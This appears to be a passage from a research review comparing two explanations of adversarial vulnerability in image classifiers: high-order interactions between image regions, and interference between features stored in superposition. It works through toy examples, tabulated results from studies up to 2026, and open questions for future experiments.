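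Removing a small group of windows does not undo a faint perturbation that covers the whole image. If 1,000 windows each add 0.01 to the correct class's lead, the total lead is 10. An attack that lowers each contribution by 0.011 reduces the lead to −1. Masking any 5% of the windows then gives a lead of −0.95, so every masked prediction is the same wrong class.

### Interactions as one source among several

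Defenders of the interaction account can accept all these counterexamples and still claim that sums and interactions are both sources of vulnerability, with interactions mattering more in deep networks. This claim is narrower than that of the 2021 paper, which set out to explain "the essential reason why and how adversarial examples emerge". It is still reasonable, because the failures of linear and additive models don't show that deep networks fail for the same reason. It also fits the modest gains from training tabular networks to avoid high-order interactions better than a single-cause explanation does.

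To support the narrower claim, researchers would need to estimate how much of an attack's damage comes from interactions in a given network. They could start by measuring the single-region term that Ren and colleagues dropped. This would take little compute, since each region needs one masked score for the clean image and one for the attacked image. But the term may understate what a region contributes when the whole image is visible.

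A more direct test would be to train additive and ordinary networks to the same clean accuracy on the same data, then attack both at several values of epsilon. If the ordinary networks did worse, the difference would roughly measure how much interactions add to the vulnerability. But the ordinary networks could also do better. In the smooth OR of 20 inputs, interactions of every size make the score almost immune to small changes, and they could have the same effect in a trained network.

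## Interference between features inside the network, 2022 to 2026

Linear and additive classifiers can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even though no two input regions interact in them, so interactions cannot explain all of the vulnerability. Another possible source is the way a layer inside the network represents features, which here means properties of the input such as stripes or a wheel. The layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per unit, and many researchers think each feature has its own direction in the space of those numbers. The more strongly the input shows a feature, the further the activity moves in that feature's direction.

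A layer with two units can fit only two features at right angles to each other, but it can store three or more if some of their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any feature that overlaps it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier receives three numbers, the evidence for "cat", "dog" and "ship", and the correct answer is by definition the class with the most evidence. The network squeezes the three numbers into two units. It stores cat evidence along the direction (1, 0), dog evidence along (0, 1) and ship evidence along (0.71, −0.71), an arrangement taken from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. It then scores each class by reading the two units along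 that class's direction:

cat score = cat + 0.71 · ship

dog score = dog − 0.71 · ship

ship score = ship + 0.71 · cat − 0.71 · dog

An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.05 can now do this:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Scores before the attack | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Scores after the attack | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

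The evidence for "dog" is still the strongest, but the network outputs "cat". The changes to the cat and dog evidence cut the dog's lead from 0.10 to 0.04, and the unrelated ship evidence cuts it by another 0.07, which puts the cat ahead. With three units, the directions could all have been at right angles, and the dog would have kept its 0.04 lead. Every score here is a weighted sum, so if each number counts as a region, the classifier has no interactions of any order.

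In a larger layer, the overlaps can be smaller and more numerous. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input might activate three of them at strength 1, adding a false reading of 0.3 to the target. Gorton and Lewis explain that a network can suppress such readings with a negative bias, which acts as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a reading of 0.3 has no effect. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by only 0.05 adds a false reading of 0.5 (100 × 0.1 × 0.05), which exceeds the threshold.

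This is close to the linear explanation of 2014, in which many small aligned changes add up. Superposition also gives a reason for the network to have those small weights.

### The first toy models

The interference account goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper's network compresses a list of features into fewer units and is trained to reconstruct the list through a ReLU layer. Vulnerability here means how much an attack worsens the reconstruction, since the network doesn't classify anything.

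The experiments varied how often each feature is absent from the input. The network keeps only as many common features as fit at right angles, but it stores more features when they are rare, with some overlap, because rare features seldom interfere. Without superposition, the weights for reconstructing the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With it, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not the attack's size limit. Each ε gives an attacker another input to change. More training data won't necessarily remove these weights, because overlapping directions can be the best solution for rare features.

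Elhage and colleagues limited each attack to a tenth of the average input's Euclidean length. Gradient attacks worked badly on very rare features, because the ReLU units output zero 99% of the time and left no gradient to follow. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, noting that there were already convincing theories of adversarial examples that didn't involve it.

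Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in August 2025, using 100 features, 20 units and 30 levels of rarity. Their attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair overlaps only one other, so the attacker cannot combine small pushes on many features, which may explain the dip.

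Both experiments varied how rare the features were, which changes the inputs as well as the overlap between features. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the trend rather than create it, because rarer features leave fewer ReLU units open to attack. That is reasonable, but a more direct test would keep the kind of input the same and change only the network's capacity to store it.

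### Changing the room for each class

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to this in a paper they released in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* and published in revised form at ICML 2026. Their toy network is a larger version of the cat, dog and ship classifier, and is also entirely linear. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they can recompute it after an attack and discard any perturbation that changes it.

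They varied the number of classes per unit, for networks with two and five units. This is the robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.2:

| Network | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The table suggests that attacks become easier mainly because more classes share each unit. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two units, but 87.2% with ten classes in five units. In two units, eight evenly spaced class directions are only 45° apart, so an input with evidence for one class also gives each neighbouring class 71% of that class's score. Adding classes could also make attacks easier by itself, because two classes would more often have nearly equal scores.

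When the network had as many units as classes, it learned directions at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attack attempts at each tested epsilon failed. Robust accuracy with one class per unit is still below 100% in the table, probably because ordinary mistakes and cases where the correct answer changed also lower it. In another control, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

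They also derived the most effective perturbation for raising class b over class a:

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where E is the matrix that compresses the input and w is a class's direction. PGD perturbations matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But this match is weak evidence for superposition. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two linear scores, and PGD should follow it in any linear classifier, whether or not the directions overlap.

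The transfer experiments are more informative. The best attack depends only on the angles between the class directions, so rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change it. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent seven classes in two units, and controlled the angles through the training data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. None of these networks had interactions in their raw scores, so transferability can vary widely for reasons other than those Zhang's group proposed.

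### Correlations in trained image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers and other networks on real images, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, then compared these changes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between measured and predicted changes was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. In networks without a narrow layer, strengthening the penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

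Part of this correlation arises because, with two units, all ten class scores depend on just two numbers. If the class directions are spread evenly around a circle, even a shift in a random direction that favours the target would give a correlation of about 0.6 on average. The measured 0.89 is well above that, so overlap does shape an attack's side effects on other classes, but this doesn't show that overlap makes the network fragile.

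The accuracy figures bear on that more directly, and they are awkward for the account. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 transformers, where overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions and the PGD attack had an epsilon of 2/255:

| Units | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with fog, noise and similar damage | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
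| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on damaged images follows clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays flat, so a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. Overlap doesn't explain it well either, since it fell to a fifth of its original value while robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy was highest in the network with the most overlap, at 20.0%, compared with 15.5% in the network with the least. When ten directions are spread as far apart as possible, any two of them have a cosine of −0.11, so the widest network had probably separated its classes about as well as it could. PGD attacks still succeeded against it.

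The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference that smaller values of epsilon could show. The features that matter may also overlap in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and their evidence for sufficiency comes from the toy networks.

Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128, and they didn't compare either attack with random noise of the same size.

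### Adversarial training and the number of features

If overlap between features makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found less superposition, but removing it completely required training with attacks that had 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference was about half that in an ordinary network. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

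They also tested versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis infer that these versions had less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. One possibility is that a robust network's activity varies along fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. (The layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50, so there is probably a mistake somewhere in the description.)

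Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with a different count. They also use sparse autoencoders, but they measure each feature's share p of the layer's total activity and calculate an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and three others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks with a known arrangement, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference value.

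Bereska and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training, the number of classes and the size of the network. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defense, while one without it has to drop some. They changed the training and only measured the number of features, and they say that the causal link between superposition and robustness remains to be established.

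A later paper, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), proposes that overlap falls as a side effect of the network having fewer features to store. It argues that adversarial training makes the network abandon fragile features, as the work of Ilyas and colleagues would suggest. The abandoned features had more interference on average than those it kept. If this explanation is right, less overlap in a robust network doesn't show that overlap caused the original vulnerability.

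### Objections from a 2026 survey

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues reviewed this evidence and concluded that the controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability. Whether deep networks generally fail for this reason is still unresolved.

Their main objection is that the strongest control, with as many units as classes, adds width rather than removing overlap at a fixed width, and the extra units could help in other ways. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than units, but researchers could still compare different arrangements of the features at the same width. In the earlier example, moving the ship direction to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between cat and dog, makes ship evidence raise both scores equally, so it can no longer change which of the two is higher. But the network would then call the original input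 a ship even without an attack, so a good test would have to compare arrangements with the same clean accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also object that studies of adversarial training count features in different ways and find different trends. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the datasets differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 has less spare capacity on ImageNet. A loss of features there would fit the pattern found by Bereska and colleagues. Bereska and colleagues also report their adversarial training results as ratios to an ordinary network, and a higher ratio need not mean more interference. On an easy task, a wide network could double its features and still have room for each of them at right angles. Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle whether the findings conflict.

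The remaining objection is that outside a synthetic task, it is hard to verify that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. This seems a minor problem for faint perturbations of photographs, since a person sees the same object before and after. It matters more for the control with as many units as classes, where any perturbation that changed the network's output also changed the correct label. Showing this required an exact rule for the label, and nobody has one for photographs, so the control can't be repeated on them in the same form.

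### How the two accounts compare

Interference doesn't require interactions between regions. In the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% to 11.1% while the interactions in the raw scores stayed at zero. The two accounts also make different predictions:

| Network | High-order interactions | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No interactions to disturb, so any weakness needs another cause | Fragile if features share directions |
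| Wider | No definite prediction | More robust, if the number of features stays the same |
| Adversarially trained | Less of the damage at high orders | Fewer features, or less harmful overlap |

The interference account explains the vulnerability of linear models better than the interaction account does, but its prediction depends on what counts as a feature. The classifier with 10,000 pixels computes a single number, the difference between the scores of its two classes. Interference is extreme if every pixel is a feature, because 10,000 features then share one dimension. If the features are instead the two classes, there is little interference to explain the vulnerability.

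The effect of network width doesn't clearly favour either account. Cheng and colleagues found more consistent interactions in wider networks, which is at most a hint that those networks are more robust. Under the interference account, extra width should improve robustness only if the network doesn't fill the added room with new features, and Stevinson and colleagues expect large models to fill it. Widening the last layer of their transformers hardly improved robustness.

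Ren and colleagues found the predicted shift away from high-order interactions under adversarial training, although other explanations also fit this result. The predicted reduction in features appeared in the toy networks but not in some of the networks that Bereska and colleagues tested.

The accounts may also partly describe the same thing, because interference can look like a high-order interaction when there is a threshold. In the earlier example with 100 overlapping features, suppose each push comes from the perturbation in a different region of the image and adds 0.005 to the target's reading. With a threshold of 0.4, the target stays at zero until more than 80 of the perturbed regions are visible, and it reaches 0.1 when all 100 are. By the curvature identity, the average interaction is then zero at every order except 79, or about 0.8n. Attacks on ResNet-18 produced their largest changes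 around that order and above. The network in this example only adds up small pushes until they pass a threshold, and has no detector for a complex combination of 80 regions.

No published study appears to have measured region interactions and feature overlap in the same network. The work on superposition does not report measurements of interactions between regions, and Zhang's group does not report measurements of overlap between internal features. Both have used ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, so both properties could be measured in that network. The narrow-layer transformers would be more useful, because an experimenter can change their overlap directly. If high-order interactions in the raw scores grew as the layer narrowed, interference would be a plausible source of them. If the interactions stayed the same, they and interference would more likely be separate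 properties of the network, and attacks at several small values of epsilon could then show which one robust accuracy varies with.
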